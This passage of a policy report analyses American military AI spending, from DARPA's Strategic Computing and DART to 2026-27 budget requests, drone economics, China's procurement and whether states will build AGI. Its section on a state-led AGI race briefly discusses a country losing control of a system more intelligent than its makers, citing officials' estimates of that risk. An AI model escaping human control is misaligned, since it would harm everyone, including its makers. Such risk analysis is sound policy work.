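Cooper raised the Japanese threat again when he went to Congress, where many members feared for American industry. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told him to look at what the Japanese had done to American car makers and advised DARPA to ask for more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn, however, had already visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path.

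In Congress, the programme was largely economic rivalry presented as defence, as the national-economy account predicts. The two partly overlapped, because a country that lost its chip industry might have to buy parts for its weapons from abroad. The main participants also supported the same budget for different reasons. Cooper saw the programme as part of President Reagan's military build-up, which fits the threat account. Kahn wanted to support his field, which fits the domestic-interest account, although he also believed that the research was vital to the country.

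The armed services had not asked for any of the three demonstrations. A Pentagon advisory panel endorsed them in 1984, but two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on SAGE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, complained that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He recommended powerful small computers, which the market was already improving. Brooks was right about where progress would come from. Kahn had overlooked the personal computer, and private investment in it eventually far exceeded DARPA's billion dollars.

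DARPA ended Strategic Computing in 1993 without achieving machine intelligence. The plan depended on advances at every level arriving on time and fitting together, and they did not. Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985, after disputes over control had split the programme between offices. That same year, Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that disrupted the programme's budget. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests a simpler reason for the mixed results, that many of the goals were premature.

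DARPA's managers dropped the parts of the research that had disappointed them, kept the successful work on computers with many processors, and renamed the effort "high performance computing". Scientific "grand challenges" replaced machine intelligence as the aim, but the strategy stayed much the same. Both the national-economy and domestic-interest accounts predict this repurposing of existing research. Fear explains it less well, since by then the Soviet Union had dissolved and few people still worried about the Fifth Generation.

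### DART and the claim that it paid for everything

The most famous military success of AI in this period was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which helped planners schedule movements from Europe when the United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia in 1990 and 1991. The planners had to match troops, vehicles, food and ammunition to ships and aircraft, and start again whenever something changed. DART came out of an automated planning programme that DARPA and the air force had begun in 1989, before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The programme received about $66 million over three phases, according to *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), an introduction to its research papers.

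Writers on AI often repeat the claim that DART's savings repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The earliest version found for this report is in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Tate dates to August 1994. Tate's version and the one Waltz gives in *Artificial Intelligence* both differ from it in important ways.

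| Source | What DART is supposed to have repaid | Authority given |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | DARPA's spending on AI over 30 years, and more | "Reportedly" |
| Tate | All US government spending on AI and expert systems over 30 years | The Commerce Department |
| Waltz | DARPA's three decades of investment in AI | DARPA |

Tate dropped the word "reportedly" and extended the claim from one agency to the whole government. Waltz named DARPA as the source, which suggests the Commerce Department was passing on the agency's own estimate. None of the three passages includes a figure for the savings or the method used to calculate them.

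To repay thirty years of DARPA's AI research, DART would have had to save at least several hundred million dollars. The Commerce Department put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year from 1989 to 1994, or $250 million for 1989 and 1990 alone. Moving an army to the Gulf was expensive enough that DART could have saved that much. But its main benefit may have been speed, and putting a dollar value on days of planners' time requires an assumption about what they would have done without it. For example, half-empty ships waste money, but nobody can say how many would have sailed that way without DART.

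Everyone who made the claim also had some interest in it. DARPA was looking for a role after the Cold War, when, as its director at the time recalled in *DARPA Director Victor Reis* (2007), the big issue was "what do you do with a DARPA?" The Commerce Department used its assessment to argue for continued federal support of AI, Waltz was making the case for public research money, and Tate was introducing work that DARPA had funded. The claim may be true, but the evidence for it is an agency's unexplained estimate of its own success. The Commerce Department's report on another tool is more useful because it compares times for a specific task. According to the report, the tool cut the time needed to plan how to load cargo aircraft from about a week to about an hour.

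DART was a narrow tool, though it relied on planning methods that researchers had developed without a military use in mind. The cost-of-security account explains it best, because DART helped the military move the same force in less time and with less effort. The account explains only DART and the planning programme behind it, since Licklider did not fund AI in 1962 to improve military logistics.

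### Driverless vehicles and supply convoys

Research on driverless vehicles continued after the army's demonstration in Strategic Computing ended. In 1995 a van with a DARPA-funded computer from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States. Waltz reports that the computer steered for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The van followed marked roads, which was far easier than crossing open country.

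In October 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded with a series of races, called Grand Challenges, in which vehicles had to drive themselves. It offered a $1 million prize for the first, held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, but no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along the 142-mile course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million. In 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws, and Carnegie Mellon won.

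DARPA officials often justified the agency's driverless-vehicle races by saying that driverless trucks could save lives. Roadside bombs were a serious threat to supply convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the 2007 contest simulated a supply mission. But Congress had set its target for driverless vehicles more than two years before the invasion of Iraq, and the target covered combat vehicles, not supply trucks. The attacks on convoys therefore cannot have started the programme, though they gave existing research a more urgent purpose.

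The desire to reduce the cost of security still explains DARPA's driverless-vehicle races better than the alternatives do, provided that cost includes casualties as well as wages. No rival was close to fielding driverless trucks, so there was no breakthrough to fear, and the prizes were too small to keep a contractor in business. The races were also a cheap way to fund speculative research, because DARPA would pay the first prize only if a vehicle finished, and many teams relied on sponsors and volunteers.

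The money produced machines that could drive across a desert but could not do much else. Many of their methods for interpreting camera and laser data had other uses, however, and private firms soon adopted them. Google hired the leader of Stanford's team and several people from rival teams for the driverless-car project it began in 2009. Soldiers were still driving the army's supply trucks in 2015, the year Congress had set for its target.

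## What military AI money buys in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large sums reported for American military AI in 2026 were requests that Congress had not approved by early December. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion, 44% more than it had for 2026. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. At least $85.2 billion (76%) of the combined $112.5 billion depended on Congress passing a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill.

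### Requests and enacted money

The bill's prospects were poor. The Pentagon was to begin the year under a stopgap law freezing its spending levels through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). President Trump called for the $350 billion again on November 12, but it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

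The money for 2026 is more certain because Congress wrote it into law. A July 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* assigns $16 billion of this to putting low-cost weapons into production, about $4.9 billion to building unmanned boats and submarines, and $450 million to using AI and autonomy in naval shipyards. The ordinary 2026 appropriations bill added $3.7 billion for early-stage research in several fields, including AI, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). The bill also added $381 million for the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology.

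The Pentagon can take years to spend money that Congress has already approved. It has until September 2029 to commit the reconciliation funds, and almost a year after the law passed, it had committed only half.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, is the most extreme example of the gap between requested and enacted funding. It took over Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the group received $225.9 million for 2026 and requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, three congressional committees backed only that $1 billion. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $3 billion. If the group gets both sums, its budget will be about 18 times what it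 was in 2026 but 7% of what it requested.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had used the reconciliation request for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up". Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or in a supplemental request for the war with Iran. But the Pentagon also put $43.4 billion of long-term missile contracts in the reconciliation request, and it plainly wanted those missiles, so putting AI money there does not show that it didn't consider AI a priority. It may have hoped that popular programmes would help pass the bill.

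### Computing, command tools and office assistants

The table shows the main AI and autonomy requests for 2027. The $58.5 billion total for AI and command networks includes about $1.2 billion that the overview does not itemise.

| Request | $ billion | Known to depend on reconciliation | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | 46.0 | Government-owned data centres and portable computing for units in the field |
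| AI integration | 6.8 | Not stated | AI in weapons, other equipment and office work |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Not stated | Software that helps commanders find targets and assign weapons to them |
| AI research | 2.2 | Not stated | New AI methods for military and business uses |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 | Drones for air, land and sea, with their software, crews and supplies |
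| Defence against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 | Interceptors and protection for bases and other sites |

The $46 billion for computing would go to regional centres, some for training AI models, and to smaller units in containers. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls its AI Arsenal, but its figures may leave out costs such as construction and operations. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, says that sum is for supercomputing and secure infrastructure. Of that, $4.2 billion would buy equipment, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

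The Pentagon cites both threat and cost to justify this computing. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War promises an "enduring strategic advantage" and calls buying scattered clusters of AI chips "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The cost argument would be convincing if the department would otherwise spend more than $46 billion on scattered clusters, but the overview doesn't estimate that spending or the savings. Saving money may explain why the Pentagon wants one shared system, but not why the system should be so large.

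Smaller requests fit the cost-of-security explanation better. An extra $500 million would pay for showcase projects that automate intelligence reporting, maintenance, manufacturing and support for cyber operations. People already do most of these jobs, so the Pentagon can compare the software with its current staff.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon announced in December 2025, gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the ChatGPT version is for unclassified work with many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Filling out travel forms is one example. (A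 dispute with the Pentagon kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.)

If GenAI.mil saved each of 3 million users an hour a month, and an hour of their time cost $50, that time would be worth $1.8 billion a year. The budget would not fall by that amount unless the Pentagon also cut posts or hired fewer contractors. Otherwise, staff would have more time for other work, which may be valuable but is much harder to measure.

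Research on AI methods would get $2.2 billion, only about 4% of the money requested for AI and command networks. The Pentagon also asked for $25.7 billion for science and technology overall, but the examples it highlights are hypersonic weapons, batteries and nuclear energy. DARPA's 2026 budget for all the fields it studies is $4.3 billion, less than a tenth of the computing request. The Pentagon's plan therefore relies mainly on models that private firms have developed, and government money goes to the machines that run them and the tasks they perform.

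### The Iran war

The American war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. It allows a rough test of how fighting changes a research budget, but it cannot have caused two earlier decisions. In December 2025, the army announced a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes President Trump calling on January 7 for a $1.5 trillion military budget. The Pentagon may already have been planning for the war when these decisions were made. Officials attributed the drone programme to lessons from "recent conflicts".

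The war probably did affect what the Pentagon bought within that total. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress in April that its request addressed shortfalls the war had revealed. The Pentagon asked for $4.8 billion to buy 373 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, partly to replace those it had fired over the past year.

In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, gives some of the breakdown:

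| Purpose | $ billion | Share of the defence request |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing munitions | 21.0 | 31% |
| Operating costs | 17.3 | 26% |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | 8% |

Lackey argues that the war has hurt military AI. Commands usually buy AI software from their operation and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, training and repairs. Hurst told Congress in May that the war had cost $29 billion, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated $34 to $42 billion. The head of the navy said his service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit instruction. Two presidential directives in June had ordered faster adoption of AI, but the emergency request included no money specifically for AI software.

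Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the funding he wants. His description of the accounts is plausible, but his evidence is about training and maintenance, and he does not name an AI contract that the Pentagon cancelled or delayed because of the war. GenAI.mil added two suppliers in August, while funding was still tight. The war may have slowed purchases by individual commands while services for the whole department continued.

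If Lackey is right, the war brought more money to missiles, because the forces had fired so many of them, and hurt funding for planning software, which had to compete with fuel. This supports the objection, raised against Taylor's theory, that danger must be fairly distant to encourage research. The threat of war can still explain the larger munitions budget, but that budget is not evidence that fear was also driving speculative research.

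### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department might give up some expensive weapons if the reconciliation bill failed. He asked how many of them officials were "willing to sacrifice in place of low-cost autonomous weapons" and compared the choice to "balancing any budget" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). His reasoning fits the cost-of-security account, since he took the need for fighting power as given and asked which weapons provide it most cheaply.

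Each price in the table is a published sum divided by a quantity. The small-drone figures come from the army's plan, as reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026), and the others come from the Pentagon's reconciliation request. The prices are approximate because several of the sums also cover expanded production or support.

| Weapon | Sum | Quantity | Approximate price each |
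|---|---|---|---|
| Small army drone | $1 billion | 340,000 | $2,900 |
| Low-cost air force cruise missile | $300 million | Up to 1,000 | $300,000 |
| JASSM-ER, an established cruise missile | $1.03 billion | 330 | $3.1 million |
| PAC-3, an interceptor for the Patriot system | $6.1 billion | 1,429 | $4.3 million |
| F-35 fighter | $6.7 billion | 53 | $127 million |

Suppose an enemy could build a missile like the low-cost one for the same $300,000, and a defender fired one PAC-3 at each. The defender would spend about $14 for every dollar the attacker spent. Crews often fire two interceptors to be safer, which would raise that to about $28. At that rate, an attacker could spend $300 million on 1,000 missiles and force the defender to spend $8.5 billion on interceptors.

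Firing two PAC-3s, which together cost $8.5 million, can still make sense if they save a far more expensive F-35 on the ground. But repeated attacks favour the attacker, which can replace its missiles much more cheaply than the defender can replace its interceptors. To match the attacker's spending while firing two interceptors at each missile, the defender would need interceptors that cost $150,000 each. This helps explain why the Pentagon wants to spend part of its $14.4 billion for drone defence on large numbers of interceptors.

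The same prices also favour cheap missiles in attack. Each hit costs about $3.9 million if 80% of JASSM-ERs reach their targets, and $1 million if only 30% of the low-cost missiles do. The cheap missile remains the better buy until its success rate falls below about 8%, or about 12% if it costs $480,000, the price implied by a Senate Armed Services Committee proposal to spend $1.43 billion on the programme and buy 3,000 missiles. This assumes that a hit from either missile does the same damage, which may not be true for a target that needs a heavy warhead.

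Small drones also cost more than their purchase price. The 2027 drone request includes $39.2 billion for autonomous systems, excluding defence against drones. Of this, $16.9 billion is for buying the machines and encouraging industry to make more. The other $22.3 billion is for supplies, shared control software, and operators and their training. If the same proportions applied to the army's small drones, each $2,900 drone would cost about $6,800 in total. Autonomy therefore may not save as much labour as its supporters hope, at least in the early years, while the forces are still training people to use it.

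Officials had talked about sacrificing expensive weapons more than they had done it. The 2027 request still had $102.2 billion for air power, including the F-35 and the new F-47 fighter and B-21 bomber. Michael's warning applied only if reconciliation failed, and as technology chief he had an interest in protecting the systems his office promoted. A 2028 request that cut a major aircraft or ship to pay for drones would be a stronger test, especially if the threat had not changed.

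### Established suppliers and new firms

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the bill mainly in terms of threat. The committee describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries. According to the committee, the year's military operations also exposed thin stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity, and slow purchases of innovative technology. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, shows how much money the bill allots to each of these concerns.

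| Proposal in the Senate bill | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Long-term contracts for nine established missiles | 40.6 |
| Purchases and modifications of the F-35, and its upkeep | 11.1 |
| Drones and drone defence | 6.2 |
| Munitions from new entrants | 1.9 |

The committee's fear of empty stockpiles affected its spending more than its complaint about slow innovation did, since the nine established missiles would get about 21 times as much money as the new ones. To help pay for munitions without taking work from shipyards, the committee spread its payments for several large ships over more than one year. Its list of areas that need more money includes drones but not AI or computing.

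Established firms would gain most from this division of the money, as the domestic-interest account predicts. But the committee also had good military reasons to choose the established missiles. Forces already knew how to use them, stocks of them had run short in a war, and factories were already making them. New firms may have had no product that could replace a long-range interceptor in 2027. The contracts fit both the threat account and the domestic-interest account.

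The E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft for air surveillance, is better evidence of legislators' influence. The Pentagon asked for no money for it in 2027, yet the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed $1.5 billion and the House Appropriations Committee $1.55 billion. Either sum is about half of the extra $3 billion that Senate appropriators proposed for the autonomous warfare group. Forecast International also names the E-7 and the navy's planned F/A-XX fighter as major reasons for the growth in research money that Congress added in 2026. These additions show that programmes can survive after the Pentagon stops asking for them, but they do not prove that jobs were the motive, because legislators may honestly disagree with the Pentagon about which aircraft it needs.

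New defence-technology firms get less than 1% of Pentagon contract dollars, according to a Reagan Foundation figure that Lackey cites. Most of them depend on government contracts to provide the return their investors expect, so they have a strong reason to lobby for a larger AI budget, as Lackey's own article does. But the $112.5 billion request for AI and autonomy is hard to attribute to firms with so small a share of the money. Large suppliers of chips, cloud computing and aircraft could also benefit, and they have more political influence.

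Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that the Pentagon had to make it easier for newcomers to compete, although it still needed traditional contractors. Congress has not consistently favoured the old firms either. The Pentagon asked for $580 million in its ordinary budget for the low-cost air force cruise missile. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $880 million, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed the $1.43 billion already mentioned. Legislators can support cheap weapons when the purchase adds to the budget and doesn't require cutting an expensive weapon.

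The Pentagon also makes an economic case for the spending. In its budget slides, it promises that investment in weapons and research will "create hundreds of thousands of jobs". The largest part of the $350 billion reconciliation request, $113.1 billion, is for the defence industry and its supplies, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals. AI and autonomy are second, at $102.5 billion. A new Economic Defense Unit would help to "proactively build national economic power", and a $1 billion fund could invest in AI hardware, among other things.

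The national-economy account describes these requests well, although fear is also part of the reason for them, because a country that cannot get minerals or chips in wartime has a military problem as well as an economic one. The investment fund is different because the Pentagon expects the fund's profits to pay for later investments. An agency concerned only with defence would have little reason to prefer a profitable supplier to an equally secure unprofitable one, except to fund more with the same money.

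### China's purchases

American officials cite China more often than any other rival. The 2027 request includes $11.7 billion to strengthen American forces in the Pacific and $2 billion in support related to Taiwan. China's own reasons are harder to compare with its spending, because its government publishes little about its military budget beyond the total. Researchers have to work from contract notices, which omit secret purchases.

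Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military and state-owned arms makers awarded in 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Some of the systems were for tracking American ships or simulating a war over Taiwan, which fits the threat account. Others were for maintenance and logistics, and were more likely bought to save money or labour. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

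Private firms matter because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. It encourages the military, civilian companies and universities to share technology, people and facilities. The government presents the policy as a way to strengthen both the armed forces and the economy, so both the threat and national-economy accounts apply. A Chinese firm that wins a contract for drone software may help the military catch up with the United States while also building a product for farms and delivery companies.

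A later Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, covered more than 2,800 notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. This suggests that China's military has opened its AI purchases to newcomers, though the number of firms is a poor guide to their share of the money. The American figure of less than 1% measures contract dollars for all military goods, so comparing it with the Chinese figure cannot show which country relies more on new firms.

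### Military and private spending

Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. That is about 50 times the $2.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research in 2027, and nearly twice its whole request for AI and command networks. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some of the private money pays for marketing or office space. It also understates private spending because it leaves out what large technology companies spend from their own revenue.

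Industry pays for most of the research, so the Pentagon has bought finished models for GenAI.mil, as the cost-of-security account predicts. The request for government-owned computing fits the threat account better, because the Pentagon could use that computing to train models on secret data that no commercial customer has.

The computing request is therefore the most important part of the budget for deciding between the two accounts, but also among the least certain to pass. If Congress rejects it, the Pentagon could move money from other programmes or rent more computing from private companies. Cutting ships or aircraft to build its own system would suggest that the Pentagon wanted exclusive AI for reasons beyond saving money. Renting would fit the cost-of-security account better, although a government that feared war might also rent if that was the fastest way to get computing power.

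## Whether military programmes will pursue general AI

An armed force can study AGI, buy it, adapt it or build it. Forecasting Chinese progress and training a new general model on a government supercomputer are both work on AGI, but training the model costs far more and needs a much stronger reason.

| Involvement | What the military does | Public American record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
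| Studying | Forecasts AGI, follows rivals' work and plans for the effects | Congress has ordered a senior committee to do this |
| Buying | Gives its staff access to commercial models | Under way for about 3 million people |
| Adapting | Connects commercial models to military data and tools, or retrains them | Official policy since June 2026 |
| Building | Pays for and controls the training of a new general model | No announced programme |

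The table covers only public information. The two main American policy documents of 2026 on military AI both provide for classified annexes, which might describe other work. But a very large training run would be hard to hide completely, because it needs so much electricity, cooling and hardware.

### The case for a state-led project

According to the threat account, a government will itself build AGI if its leaders believe that a rival is close to building it and that coming second would be disastrous. Leaders who think the rival is far behind can wait, and leaders who expect to catch up within months have little to fear from coming second.

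The best-known proposal for a state-led project came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and money, and the defence secretary to give their supplies top priority. It did not call for government laboratories. Companies also ran much of the original Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and everything they produced.

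The argument for racing is that a small lead might grow. If AI could do AI research, the first country to have such AI could use it to build better AI while its rival was still catching up. A commercial product that the rival could also buy would not provide such a lead.

Suppose access to commercial AGI would cost a state $2 billion a year, and an equally good system under its exclusive control would cost $20 billion. If defeat in a major war would cost $5 trillion, the extra $18 billion is worth paying only if exclusive control reduces the yearly chance of defeat by at least 0.36 percentage points. People who think the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world would expect a far larger reduction. Others, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think espionage would soon eliminate any lead, which would make exclusive control worth very little.

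Rendall and colleagues take the stakes seriously but oppose the race, partly because the United States might lose it. They also think a race would make war more likely. Nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A country that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a source of tension. A country in a hurry may also neglect safety and lose control of a system more intelligent than its makers, which would endanger everyone, including the country that won the race.

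There are reasons to doubt that AGI would provoke a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Leaders would have to take AGI very seriously before fighting over it, much as they would before starting a project to build it.

The danger of losing control of AI is harder to weigh because nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose losing control would be 20 times as bad as defeat by a rival, and racing would cut the chance of defeat by ten percentage points. Racing would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point.

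DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey does not establish how common this view is in the department, but it suggests that fear can discourage a state project as well as motivate one. The threat account predicts a crash programme only where leaders fear the rival more than they fear the technology.

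Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme would respond to a threat that does not yet exist and might help to create it. The absence of a threat would not necessarily prevent such a programme, since fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project although Germany's uranium research never came close to producing one.

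### What Congress has ordered

Congress has so far only ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, and it has weakened that order. *S. 2604*, a Senate bill (Rounds, 2025), proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in July 2025. The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Under the bill, the committee would consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as ways to pay for adopting AGI. These are common tools of industrial policy, and the national-economy account would predict their use.

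Congress enacted a revised version that December as Section 1535 of the annual defence act. The revision changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, removed the definition of AGI, and replaced the list of funding tools with a general instruction to estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that AI would require. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) also adds a duty to consider how humans could override advanced AI.

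The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and it ends on December 31, 2027, eleven months after its report is due.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the difficult disagreements. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee, but by June 30 there was no public sign that it had. No later announcement seems to have appeared, though the law does not require one.

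The strongest public argument for the committee is about threat. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the committee. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise. He asked whether AI that improves itself could give one side a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for that, and whether the United States could detect a secret data centre. A government would need those answers before it could justify a crash programme on grounds of threat.

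House member Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June that the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and defences against Chinese spies. Such a project would be closer to a true Manhattan Project than what the Commission proposed, because the department itself would lead the work. But the amendment calls only for an assessment, and offering it does not commit Congress to anything.

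Studying AGI costs a government so little that the decision to do it is weak evidence of motive. A government that thought AGI unlikely might still pay a few officials to study it as insurance. Basumallik and colleagues also note that committees set up for such study sometimes do more to signal to Congress than to bring about serious action.

### General work at commercial prices

Much military work is general intellectual labour. In one day, a staff officer may read intelligence reports, rewrite an order, work out whether the fuel will last and explain the answer to a commander. Separate narrow programs could do each of these tasks, but somebody would have to build and maintain every one.

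Suppose a narrow program costs $10 million per task, while a general model costs $300 million for the whole department plus $1 million to fit it to each task. The general model is cheaper if the department has at least 34 tasks. For 10 tasks, it costs $310 million, compared with $100 million for narrow programs. For 500 tasks, it costs $800 million, compared with $5 billion.

On the cost-of-security account, militaries will want general systems but will buy them rather than build them for as long as private firms pay for development. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted in January follows this pattern closely. Its seven leading projects include AI agents for planning campaigns and choosing targets, combat simulations, and agents for office work, but none of them involves training a new general model. Hegseth instead told the department to draw on the "hundreds of billions"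 that private investors were putting into American AI.

The strategy's language is much closer to the threat account. Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also wants vendors' newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That rule would keep the armed forces up to date, but it cannot give them an exclusive lead, because the public could be using the same model up to a month earlier.

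The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on June 5, makes it general policy for security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Agencies may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also orders a plan for secure computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The government could use these facilities to run models it has bought or to train new ones, so the exception for internal development could become important even if the policy's wording stays the same.

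By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $800 million would be less than 1% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2024. The contracts help the Pentagon use general AI, but they probably do little to bring AGI closer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A government that depends on private suppliers has to accept their terms or find other suppliers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". It then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

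The January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The memorandum issued after the dispute went further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

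The dispute gave the government a reason to stop relying on private firms, so its response is a useful test. The government changed its contracts and suppliers and announced no plan to build a replacement for Anthropic's model, which fits the cost-of-security account. But the Pentagon also gave up one of the best available models. A buyer interested only in price and performance might have accepted the two limits and kept using the model for the many office tasks they did not affect. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

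The threat account can explain why the Pentagon would pay for control, since a supplier's refusal could be disastrous in a war. But officials may want control simply because they believe an elected government, not a company, should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool. They could believe this even if the country had no rival.

Using several suppliers protects a government more cheaply than building its own model, provided the suppliers do not all refuse at once. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. An additional 5% chance of something that makes all three withdraw together, such as a shared safety concern, would make the risk about 50 times as high and give the government a much stronger reason to own a model.

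A government that wanted its own general AI might not be able to build one quickly. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States is a major customer for a technology it "cannot replicate". If so, the lack of a state AGI project is weaker evidence about motive than it seems, because a government may want exclusive control but be unable to get it. It could still try to hire a laboratory's staff or take over the laboratory.

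### New names for old programmes

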